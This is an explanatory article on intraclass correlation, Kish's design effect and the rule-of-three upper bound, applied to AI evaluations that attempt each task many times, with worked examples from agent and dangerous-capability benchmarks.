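# Design effects and intraclass correlation when AI evaluation tasks are attempted many times

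## Many attempts on few tasks, and the usual bound when all of them fail

In survey statistics, the intraclass correlation measures how alike members of the same group are. The design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish established, measures how much precision a sample loses because of that likeness. For example, interviewing fifty people in each of twenty villages produces a thousand interviews, but because neighbours tend to resemble one another, these give a less precise estimate of a national average than a thousand interviews scattered over the whole country would.

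Many evaluations of AI models give a model a set of tasks, run it many times on each one, and score each result as a pass or a fail. The tasks correspond to the villages and the attempts to the people in them. If a model nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, a thousand attempts on twenty tasks can carry much less information about its wider capability than a thousand independent trials. The loss matters most when every attempt fails. The observed success rate is then zero, so evaluators can instead report an upper limit on the true rate, which depends directly on how many independent trials they assume they ran.

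### Why evaluators run a task more than once

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token and give exactly the same answer each time.

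In practice, setting the temperature to 0 does not make repeated attempts identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with automated tests. One agent at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. The causes include floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests. Small differences then grow because each step feeds into the next. Two runs at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

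Repeated attempts also reveal successes that a single attempt would probably miss. In the same experiments, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five. For dangerous capabilities, an occasional success can be the finding that matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model finished the attack in three of the ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). At that rate, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing.

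### The grid of tasks and attempts

Results of this kind form a grid with one row for each task and one column for each attempt. The following notation describes it.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | i = 1, …, J | One evaluation problem with a pass/fail score; J is the number of tasks |
| Attempt | m per task | One run of the model on one task |
| Total attempts | n = Jm | All runs together, when every task gets the same number |
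| Per-task success probability | p_i | The chance that a fresh attempt at task i succeeds, with model, tools and settings held fixed |
| Mean success rate | μ | The average of p_i over the population of tasks |

The per-task success probability p_i differs from the success rate that an evaluator observes. If p_i is 0.02, fifty attempts produce one success on average, but about 36% of the time they produce none. p_i also depends on the model. It rose for a second AISI simulation, called Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview could not complete but a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model) completed in three of ten attempts when AISI tested it.

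The mean μ can hide large differences between tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of a population in which an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest. The mean success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, although no task has that success probability.

Their framework and the calculations below both assume conditional independence, meaning that attempts at a task are independent once the task is fixed. Each attempt at task i is then like a toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p_i. Attempts at the same task can still have very similar results, because they all share the same p_i. If p_i is 0.001 for one task and 0.999 for another, nearly all the attempts at each task will agree, even though none of them affects another.

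Whether the independence assumption holds depends on how the evaluator runs the attempts. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a protocol that supports it. Every attempt restarts both the environment and the agent's history, and no attempt receives a solution or score from an earlier one. The protocol also separates infrastructure failures from agent failures. An evaluator may replace an attempt spoiled by a technical fault, but a refusal or an exhausted computing budget still counts as a failure. This separation matters for independence because one broken server can spoil a whole batch of attempts.

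An expert who probes a model by hand usually violates the assumption that attempts are independent. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a tester who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply. She counts this as one trial, and a second would require starting over with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

Reports do not always make the grid of tasks and attempts clear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to harm at least once, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users encounter.

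### An upper bound from zero successes

Strong models still fail every task in some categories. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one test suite but none in the hardest class, Elite.

Estimating a success rate of zero after such a result can easily be wrong. AdvBench, a common safety test set, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would get through 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer 59.4% of the time. A confidence bound instead gives the largest success probability reasonably compatible with the result.

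Suppose that a model makes n attempts, that each succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The bound U is the value of p at which it has shrunk to exactly 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, and therefore U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true p were higher than U, the chance of n failures in a row would have been less than 5%. For confidence 1 − α, the upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials.

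The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, so 0.05^(1/n) can be written as e^(−2.996/n), which is close to 1 − 2.996/n when n is large. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is therefore roughly 3/n. This approximation is always slightly above the exact bound, which makes it conservative.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" widely known in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that medical authors were already discussing it by 1975 and that its origin is unknown. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule and applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in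 100, depending on the size of the series. The rule is tolerably accurate even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, against an exact value of about 14%.

The exact formula above is the zero-success case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For any number of successes k in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer successes is 5%. A two-sided 95% interval allots only 2.5% to each end, which raises the upper limit after zero successes to about 3.7/n. The bounds here are one-sided unless stated otherwise.

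Tight bounds need many trials. Kaur puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs at 0.57% after none in 520 independent trials, and at 0.14% after none in 2,100. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that an auditor would need at least 2,995 human-written documents, with no false alarms, to bring the bound on an AI-text detector's false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

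The 95% means that, over many repetitions, bounds computed this way fall below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Mandap and colleagues caution against the common misreading that this particular system's true rate has a 95% probability of lying below U. Calculating that probability would require a prior belief about the rate. The guarantee also requires the evaluator to fix n in advance. An evaluator who decides when to stop based on the results so far needs a different method.

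### The two assumptions behind the bound

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and all have the same success probability. The textbook *Statistics for Business* gives both as conditions for the rule of three. Repeated attempts on a set of tasks do not generally meet both conditions at once.

The assumption of a common success probability can be far from true for coding agents. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and succeeded in 19.5% of all runs. If every run had had that same chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight runs on about 18% of the tasks (22 or 23), and almost certainly would not have solved any task in all eight. In fact, it failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10.

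The split was even sharper for a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of the model on each of 50 computer-use tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks in every run, six in none, and the other two in four of the five runs. For 48 of the 50 tasks, any single run would have given the same result as the other four.

Which assumption fails depends on whether the tasks are treated as fixed or as a random sample from a wider population. If they are fixed, conditional independence makes all the attempts independent, but the success probabilities p_i differ between tasks. If they are a random sample, every attempt has the same chance of success, μ, before its task is known, but attempts at the same task are no longer independent, because one success suggests that the task is easy and makes another success more likely. The intraclass correlation measures the strength of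 this dependence.

### A thousand failures on twenty tasks

In an example evaluation, a model attempts each of J = 20 tasks m = 50 times and fails all n = 1,000 attempts.

An evaluator who treats all the attempts as independent trials with one common success probability gets the naive binomial bound. This upper bound on the model's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.30%, about one in 334. An evaluator who counts each task as a single trial gets 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%, about one in seven. The second bound is more than 46 times the first, though both come from the same formula and the same failures.

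Each is the natural answer in one extreme case. If every task in the population had the same success probability, fifty attempts at one task would be as informative as one attempt at each of fifty tasks, and 0.30% would be right. If the model instead always succeeded or always failed at any given task, the other 49 attempts would only repeat the result of the first, and the evaluation would amount to twenty trials.

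For the second case, imagine a large population of tasks in which the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so that μ is 10%. The chance that twenty randomly chosen tasks are all unsolvable is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The evaluation would then end in 1,000 failures, and its naive bound of 0.30% would be more than thirty times too low. A thousand independent trials at a success rate of 10% would practically never all fail.

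Real models fall between these extremes, and the appropriate bound also depends on whether the evaluator wants to describe the model's success on these twenty tasks or on others like them. The evaluator still has to determine which of the two numbers, or what value between them, the thousand failures support for each claim.

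## How alike are two attempts at the same task

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same randomly chosen task, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It measures where a set of attempts lies between the two extreme cases behind the bounds of 0.30% and 13.9%.

The statistician Ronald Fisher defined the intraclass correlation as the correlation between a random pair of observations from one group. Others define it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) treats Fisher's definition as the more general. For independent attempts at pass/fail tasks, the two definitions give the same number.

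### Why independent attempts become correlated

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outcomes of two attempts at a randomly chosen task i, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Averaged over tasks, each attempt succeeds with probability μ. Each outcome equals its own square, so its variance is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

Once the task is fixed, the attempts are independent and both succeed with probability p_i². Averaging over the population of tasks, the probability of two successes is E[p_i²], where E stands for the average. The covariance of the two outcomes is this probability minus the product of their means:

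Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[p_i²] − μ² = Var(p_i).

Both outcomes have variance μ(1 − μ), so dividing by it turns the covariance into the correlation:

ρ = Var(p_i) / [μ(1 − μ)].

The two outcomes are correlated only because we don't know which task is being attempted. If we know p_i, the first outcome doesn't help us predict the second.

The formula also gives the second definition, in which ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The total variance μ(1 − μ) is the sum of Var(p_i), which comes from those differences, and E[p_i(1 − p_i)], which comes from chance variation between attempts at the same task.

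The proof assumes conditional independence, which can be tested with repeated sessions. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used a public log in which a small language model attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something other than the problem made attempts within a session alike, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance would explain. The extra variation amounted to a correlation of only about 0.0007, compared with about 0.40 between two attempts at the same problem, so nearly all the similarity came from the problems. However, these attempts were self-contained written answers, and agents that share servers or software environments have more ways to affect one another.

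### From equally hard tasks to all-or-nothing tasks

If all tasks are equally hard, every p_i equals μ, the variance of p_i is zero, and ρ = 0. A model that succeeds at a task once is then no more likely to succeed on another attempt at that task than on an attempt at a different one.

At the other extreme, the model either always succeeds or always fails at each task. Because p_i lies between 0 and 1, p_i² never exceeds p_i, so E[p_i²] is at most μ and Var(p_i) is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). The variance reaches this maximum, and ρ reaches 1, only if every p_i is 0 or 1. *Understanding between-cluster variation in prevalence* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2021) therefore describes the ICC as the percentage of the largest possible variance that a population attains, given its mean. In a survey of villages, for example, village size has an ICC of 1 because everyone in a village gives the same answer.

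ρ cannot be negative here, since a variance cannot be. A negative correlation would require attempts to get in each other's way. That could happen if a test server held a single secret file and the first successful attempt deleted it, but such attempts would not be independent given the task.

Most populations fall in between. In Milletarì and Kundu's two-group population, 75% of tasks have a success probability of 0.2 and 25% have a success probability of 0.8, so the mean is 0.35. The variance of p_i is 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.35)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.35)² = 0.0675, and μ(1 − μ) is 0.2275. Dividing the first by the second gives ρ ≈ 0.30. About 30% of the variance in outcomes therefore comes from the difference between the two kinds of task, and the other 70% comes from chance in attempts at the same kind of task.

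### The chance of succeeding again

A ratio of variances is hard to picture, but ρ has a more concrete reading. Suppose that an attempt has just succeeded. The chance that a fresh attempt at the same task also succeeds is the probability of two successes divided by the probability of one:

P(success again) = E[p_i²] / μ = μ + ρ(1 − μ).

The last step uses E[p_i²] = μ² + ρμ(1 − μ), which is the formula for ρ rearranged. *Conditional Relative Risk* (Buitrago, Sosa and Melo, 2023) derives the same expression for the chance of success after a success, μ + ρ(1 − μ), for patients whom doctors examine repeatedly. It also gives the chance of success after a failure, (1 − ρ)μ. The difference between the two is ρ, so the intraclass correlation is how much higher the chance of success is after a success than after a failure.

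In the two-group population, a second attempt at the same task has a 54% chance of success if the first succeeded and 25% if it failed, a difference of about 30 percentage points. A direct calculation confirms the first figure. If the first attempt succeeded, the probability that the task is easy is 0.25 × 0.8 / 0.35, or 57%, so the chance that the second succeeds is 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.2, or 54%.

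When successes are rare, ρ is close to the success rate on retrying a solved task. The gap between the two is μ(1 − ρ), which is never more than μ. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts overall but in 31% of retries after a success, ρ is about 0.30. The ratio of these two rates, here about 31, is the factor by which one success multiplies the chance of another. Chatfield and Farewell cite this ratio as R = 1 + ρ(1 − μ)/μ, which other researchers proposed for planning medical trials.

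The retry reading holds only if the evaluator picks a success at random and reruns its task. Picking a task at random from those with at least one success gives a different answer when each task has had many attempts. For example, a model might succeed with probability 0.9 on 1% of tasks, 0.02 on another 9%, and never on the rest. Rerunning the task from a randomly chosen success would then succeed 75% of the time, because most successes come from the easy tasks. After fifty attempts at each task, however, most tasks with any success belong to the harder group, where the model succeeded once or twice by luck. The average success probability among solved tasks is therefore only 15%, and using that figure as ρ would give a fifth of the true value.

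In the example evaluation, the thousand failures include no success to retry, so they leave this rate unobserved.

### What a low success rate allows

If no task in the population has a success probability above p_max, no retry can succeed more often than that. Setting μ + ρ(1 − μ) ≤ p_max and solving for ρ gives

ρ ≤ (p_max − μ) / (1 − μ).

ρ equals this limit when the model's success probability is p_max on some tasks and zero on the others. The limit never exceeds p_max, so an evaluator with good reason to believe that a model solves no task of a certain kind more than one time in ten can take ρ to be at most 0.1 for those tasks.

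That belief has to apply to the whole population of tasks. Fifty failures in fifty attempts at one task give a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the model's success probability for that task, but they don't limit it for tasks outside the sample. A sample of 20 tasks can easily miss a small group that the model solves reliably.

A low mean success rate places no useful limit on ρ unless p_max is also limited. The populations in this table all have a mean success rate of 1%.

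| Population of tasks | ρ | Success rate on retrying after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has success probability 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2% | 0.003 | 1.3% |
| One task in 10 at 10%, the rest at zero | 0.09 | 10% |
| One task in 50 at 50%, the rest at zero | 0.49 | 50% |
| One task in 100 always solved, the rest never | 1 | 100% |

Medical statisticians usually expect an ICC near the top of the table. For trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, Chatfield and Farewell propose as a rule of thumb that a plausible ICC is no higher than the overall rate of the outcome, and never above one third. They derive the rule from the most evenly spread (maximum-entropy) distribution of p_i for each mean, arguing that real groups rarely differ more than this distribution implies. Data from British general practices agree with the rule. ICCs there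 average about 0.008 for outcomes that affect 1% of patients and 0.08 for those that affect half.

Applied to a model with a 1% success rate, the rule would cap ρ at about 0.01, but there is little reason to trust it there. Patients at the same clinic differ in most of what decides their outcomes. Repeated attempts at a task involve the same model and the same problem, and the model may simply be able to solve it or not. Chatfield and Farewell accept that their rule fails when groups are of two distinct kinds, and that ICCs can then approach 1.

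Published results for AI agents break this rule. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It answered correctly in 6.6% of runs, and the ICC was 0.304, more than four times what the rule would allow. By the retry formula, after GPT-4o answers one of these questions correctly, it has about a 35% chance of answering the same question correctly on another run.

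### One correlation for each model, task set and pass mark

ρ describes how success probabilities vary across a population of tasks, and those probabilities depend on the model. On the same 26 questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found an ICC of 0.629 for GPT-5, about twice the figure for GPT-4o, along with an accuracy of 44.2%. An evaluator who carried the older model's value over to the newer one would have badly understated how alike its attempts were. For similar reasons, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends a separate estimate for each arm of a medical trial with a yes/no outcome.

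The tools, instructions and time limit given to a model also matter. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tried 432 configurations of a coding agent on each of four scientific tasks. The information they gave the agent affected its results more than its time limit or the size of its underlying model did. Even with the same model, a prompt that explains how to do the hard tasks could bring their success probabilities closer to those of the easy tasks, which would lower ρ.

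Combining tasks of different difficulty can create a correlation that is absent within each difficulty level. Suppose a model has success probability 0.2 on every task in one collection and 0.8 on every task in another. Within each collection, ρ is zero. In an equal mixture of the two, μ is 0.5, the variance of p_i is 0.09, and ρ is 0.36. A benchmark that covers everything from beginner exercises to expert problems will therefore tend to have a higher ρ than any one of its difficulty levels.

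ρ also depends on what counts as a success. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, scored the same conversations on several measures. For task completion, the scenario accounted for 27% to 31% of the variance, depending on the agent. For faithfulness, the range was 17% to 25%, and for some other measures the share was close to zero.

### Correlated scores and correlated passes

Many evaluations record a numerical score, such as the number of steps an agent completed, and count a pass when the score reaches a threshold. The correlation that matters for passes is between indicators, variables that are 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The scores contain more detail, but Noonan (2026) proves in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that using their correlation for passes can give an answer that is too high or too low.

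His counterexample uses pairs of scores between 0 and 1. The first score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Half the time the second score equals the first, and the other half it equals one minus the first, so a first score of 0.95 is paired with either 0.95 or 0.05.

Pass/fail results on the same task can be correlated even when the underlying scores are not. Suppose each task has a value v, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and every attempt at it scores either v or 1 − v with equal probability. All tasks then have the same average score, 0.5, and the scores of two attempts at the same task have zero correlation. If an attempt passes when it scores above 0.9, only the fifth of tasks with v above 0.9 can be passed, and each attempt at them passes half the time. The overall pass rate μ is therefore 0.1. After a pass, a retry succeeds half the time, so the correlation between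 pass/fail results is ρ = (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 4/9. Someone who used the score correlation instead would conclude that attempts at the same task were no more alike than attempts at different tasks.

Real data can show the same contrast. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions by how strongly a language model judged each one unanswerable, and grouped them by the paragraph they referred to. The estimated ICC of the scores was −0.003. Applying a threshold at the 90th percentile raised it to 0.064. Shuffling the questions between paragraphs would rarely give an ICC above 0.007 for these thresholded scores.

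Under a different kind of dependence, the correlation between scores overstates the correlation between passes. Suppose that each score is the sum of a level shared by all attempts at the task and fresh noise for each attempt, both normally distributed, and that the scores of two attempts have correlation 0.6. The correlation between passes is then below 0.6, and it falls further as the pass mark rises, whereas in the coin-toss example it rises with the pass mark.

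| Share of attempts that pass | ρ for passes, Gaussian scores with correlation 0.6 | ρ for passes, coin-toss scores with correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Noonan shows that, as the threshold moves toward the top of the range, ρ approaches the same limit as the chance that one attempt passes given that another has. This limit is zero for Gaussian scores (unless they are perfectly correlated) and one half for the coin-toss scores. Even in the Gaussian case, attempts remain far from independent when passes are rare. At a 1% pass rate, a second attempt passes about 19% of the time if the first did.

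The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities, where passing often means completing a long task that models mostly fail. In a simulated attack like AISI's 32-step one, evaluators could measure how alike attempts are in whether they reach the tenth step. Extrapolating to the last step would require an assumption about the shape of the dependence, and the two columns of the table show how much the result changes with that assumption.

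Statistical software can introduce a similar error. Analysts often fit pass/fail data with a logistic model, which treats each outcome as the result of a hidden continuous score crossing a threshold. Some programs then report the ICC of the hidden scores rather than of the outcomes themselves. Eldridge, Ukoumunne and Carlin (2009), in *The Intra-Cluster Correlation Coefficient in Cluster Randomized Trials*, note that the usual ICC for yes/no outcomes has no direct relation to the parameters of the most common such model. The two ICCs can be very different when the outcome is rare. Chatfield and Farewell describe a hospital-cleaning trial with an infection rate of 0.04%, in which the ICC was 0.1 on the hidden scale and 0.0001 for the infections.

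### The beta distribution

Some calculations need the full distribution of the p_i, including the chance that a task produces no success in fifty attempts. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two positive parameters, here a and b. Its mean is μ = a/(a + b) and its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). Dividing the variance by μ(1 − μ) gives ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), and solving for the parameters gives

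a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The mean and the correlation therefore determine the whole curve. Together with independent attempts at each task, it forms the beta-binomial model.

The curve makes it easier to judge whether a value of ρ is large. Chatfield and Farewell give the example of μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.04, for which a = 2.4 and b = 21.6. The middle 95% of groups then have probabilities from 2% to 25%. In this case, tasks can differ more than tenfold in their chance of success even though the correlation is only 0.04.

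With a mean success rate of 1%, the shape of the distribution changes greatly as ρ grows. At ρ = 0.005, a is about 2 and the curve has a single peak near 0.5%. At ρ = 0.1, a is 0.09 and most tasks have success rates close to zero, with a long thin tail of easier tasks. Above about ρ = 0.5, b also drops below 1 and a second, much smaller peak appears near 100%. The peak at zero appears when a falls below 1, which happens once ρ exceeds μ/(1 + μ), or roughly the mean success rate. Using the medical rule of thumb therefore comes close to assuming that there is no peak at zero.

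Choosing a beta curve is still an assumption, because different populations can share the same μ and ρ. In one row of the table of populations with a 1% mean, a tenth of the tasks have a 10% success rate and the rest have a success rate of zero, which gives ρ = 0.09. A beta distribution with the same mean and correlation has a = 0.1 and b = 9.9. In fifty attempts per task, the model would solve about 10% of the tasks at least once in the first population and about 17% in the second.

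## What correlation does to the effective number of attempts

For a given number of tasks and attempts per task, how precisely an evaluation measures the mean success rate depends only on μ and ρ. The design effect measures how much the correlation reduces that precision. Two populations of tasks with the same μ and ρ therefore give equally precise estimates, although they can differ in how many tasks a model ever solves.

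### A ratio of variances

Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in his 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Statisticians already used a similar quantity, the Lexis ratio, at the end of the 19th century, and Kish and others published ratios of this kind from the late 1940s.

The definition covers any estimate and any way of drawing a sample:

DEFF = (variance of the estimate under the actual design) / (variance of the same estimate from the same number of independent trials).

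Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, pair the design effect (DEFF) with the effective sample size, n_eff = n/DEFF, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. Standard errors and confidence interval widths grow with the square root of the design effect. If DEFF is 4, an evaluation's effective sample size is a quarter of its nominal sample size, and its confidence intervals should be twice as wide as those calculated by assuming independent trials.

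### Adding up the covariances

Let p̂ be the share of all n = Jm attempts that succeed. The outcome of each attempt has variance μ(1 − μ), and the outcomes of two attempts at the same task have covariance ρμ(1 − μ). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One task has m attempts and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of successes on it has variance

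mμ(1 − μ) + m(m − 1)ρμ(1 − μ) = mμ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the evaluator draws the tasks independently from a population, attempts at different tasks are uncorrelated and the variances for the J tasks simply add. Dividing the total by n² turns the variance of a count into the variance of a share:

Var(p̂) = μ(1 − μ)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

For n independent trials the variance would be μ(1 − μ)/n. The ratio of the two is Kish's formula,

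DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Even a weak correlation matters because there are so many pairs of attempts. Fifty attempts at a task contribute 50 variances but 2,450 covariances. At ρ = 0.05, each covariance is a twentieth of a variance, but the covariances add up to almost two and a half times the sum of the variances.

Maurice Kendall derived the formula in much the same way in his foreword to Kish, Groves and Krotki's 1976 monograph, *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*. He expected ρ to fall between 0 and 0.2 in practice. Kalton and colleagues put many survey variables near zero and others at 0.03 to 0.05, with rare exceptions such as access to a village clinic. At ρ = 0.05, twenty interviews per village give a design effect of 1.95. Design effects in AI evaluations can be much larger. Mustahsan and colleagues found an ICC of 0.304 for GPT-4o on hard GAIA questions. With 64 runs per question,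 that gives a design effect of about 20, so their 1,664 runs were equivalent to about 83 independent runs.

Bay and Yearick point out that the formula still holds when some pairs of attempts are more correlated than others, as long as ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. For example, attempts that share a long opening passage are more alike than attempts that diverge early. The derivation does require the same number of attempts at every task, a condition that Lynn and Gabler attach to Kish's expression.

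### Splitting the variance into two parts

The law of total variance gives the same result as a sum of two terms. The first is the variance of p̂ with the tasks held fixed, averaged over possible draws of tasks, and the second is the variance that comes from drawing different tasks. More attempts per task reduce only the first term.

Once the tasks are fixed, p̂ is an average of independent attempts. Its expected value is the average of the J success probabilities p_i, and its variance is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by Jm. Over repeated draws of tasks, the expected value itself varies, with variance Var(p_i)/J. Therefore

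Var(p̂) = Var(p_i)/J + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(Jm).

By the definition of ρ, the between-task variance Var(p_i) is ρμ(1 − μ), and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the remaining (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ). Substituting both gives

Var(p̂) = μ(1 − μ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / J.

Multiplying the bracket, ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, by m gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so the two derivations agree. Extra attempts at each task reduce only the term (1 − ρ)/m, so only adding tasks reduces the effect of the term ρ.

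The example evaluation had 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each. All thousand attempts failed, so ρ can't be estimated from them. If ρ were 0.3, which is close to the figure for GPT-4o, the design effect would be 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, and the thousand attempts would have an effective sample size of about 64. The bracket would be 0.3 + 0.014, so about 96% of the variance would come from which twenty tasks the evaluator drew.

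Milletarì and Kundu use a simulation to show how much the usual calculation can understate the standard error. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly from the range between 0 and 1, then simulated repeated attempts at each task. With 20 attempts per task, the overall success rate was 48.25%. The standard error was 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping of attempts into tasks. When they pooled all 400 attempts as if each were a separate task, it was 0.025, too small by a factor of 2.93.

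Kish's formula predicts an error of about this size. Probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so ρ is 1/3. The design effect for 20 attempts is 7.3, and its square root is 2.7. The simulated factor was slightly larger because the 20 tasks drawn happened to vary more than the population does.

More attempts per task would not have helped much. Chance within tasks contributed a standard error of only 0.020, and removing it entirely would have lowered the total from 0.073 to 0.071. But the pooled standard error keeps shrinking as attempts are added. It would be about 0.011 at 100 attempts per task, even though the evaluator would still have seen only 20 tasks.

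In this simulation, the 95% intervals based on both standard errors contain the true mean of 50%, so a single run isn't enough to reveal the mistake. Over many repetitions with 20 attempts per task, the pooled interval would contain the true mean only about 53% of the time.

### The ceiling on repeated attempts

Dividing n_eff by the number of tasks gives the effective number of attempts per task, m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. As m increases, this number grows quickly at first and then almost stops growing.

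| Attempts per task | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 6.90 | 2.70 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 14.49 | 3.18 | 1.42 |
| No limit | 20.00 | 3.33 | 1.43 |

When m is large, the denominator is close to mρ, so the effective number of attempts approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Bay and Yearick call this limit the correlation ceiling. They show that a task reaches half of it after (1 − ρ)/ρ attempts, which is 19 at ρ = 0.05 and fewer than three at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0.7, the first attempt already exceeds half of the ceiling.

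At ρ = 0.3, the ceiling for the whole example evaluation is 20/0.3, or about 67 effective attempts. The evaluator has reached 64. Ten attempts per task would have given 54 with a fifth of the runs.

Bay and Yearick also calculate what each further attempt is worth. The m-th attempt at a task adds roughly

(1 − ρ) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]²

effective attempts. At ρ = 0.1, the tenth attempt adds about 0.25 and the hundredth about 0.008. For large m the value falls with the square of m, so ten times as many attempts leave each new one worth about a hundredth as much. They conclude that a thousand attempts carry the information of roughly the first ten, which overstates the point. By their own formula, the first ten attempts are worth 5.3 independent ones and the thousand are worth 9.9. The thousand attempts match ten *independent* attempts, not the first ten at the same task.

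The ceiling can be very low on real problems. Bay and Yearick used public logs in which two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model attempted school and competition mathematics problems 10,000 times each. They estimated ρ at 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the model and the problem set. The 10,000 attempts at a problem therefore gave about as much information about average accuracy as two independent attempts.

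They present the design effect as long established, and medical statisticians also knew about the ceiling. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, studied trials in which researchers can recruit more patients but not more clinics or villages. To check whether such a trial is possible, they multiply n, the number of people per arm needed if people were assigned individually, by ρ. A trial that assigns whole groups needs more than nρ groups per arm, however large the groups are.

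They applied the check to a planned trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 teams of midwives in each arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, a trial that randomized individual mothers would need 385 per arm. With an ICC of 0.005, each arm needs a minimum of about two teams, and the planned 20 teams would need only 22 mothers each. With an ICC of 0.07, each arm needs at least 27 teams, so 20 teams could not reach 80% power however many mothers each included. The smallest rise they could detect with that power would be 12 percentage points. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* gives a similar limit for trials with five groups in each arm. Once the ICC exceeds 0.079, no group size gives these trials an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

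Suppose an evaluator wants to measure a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. That takes about 384 independent trials. If the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3, the evaluator needs at least 116 tasks, no matter how many times each is rerun. With only 20 tasks, the margin of error cannot fall below about 12 points.

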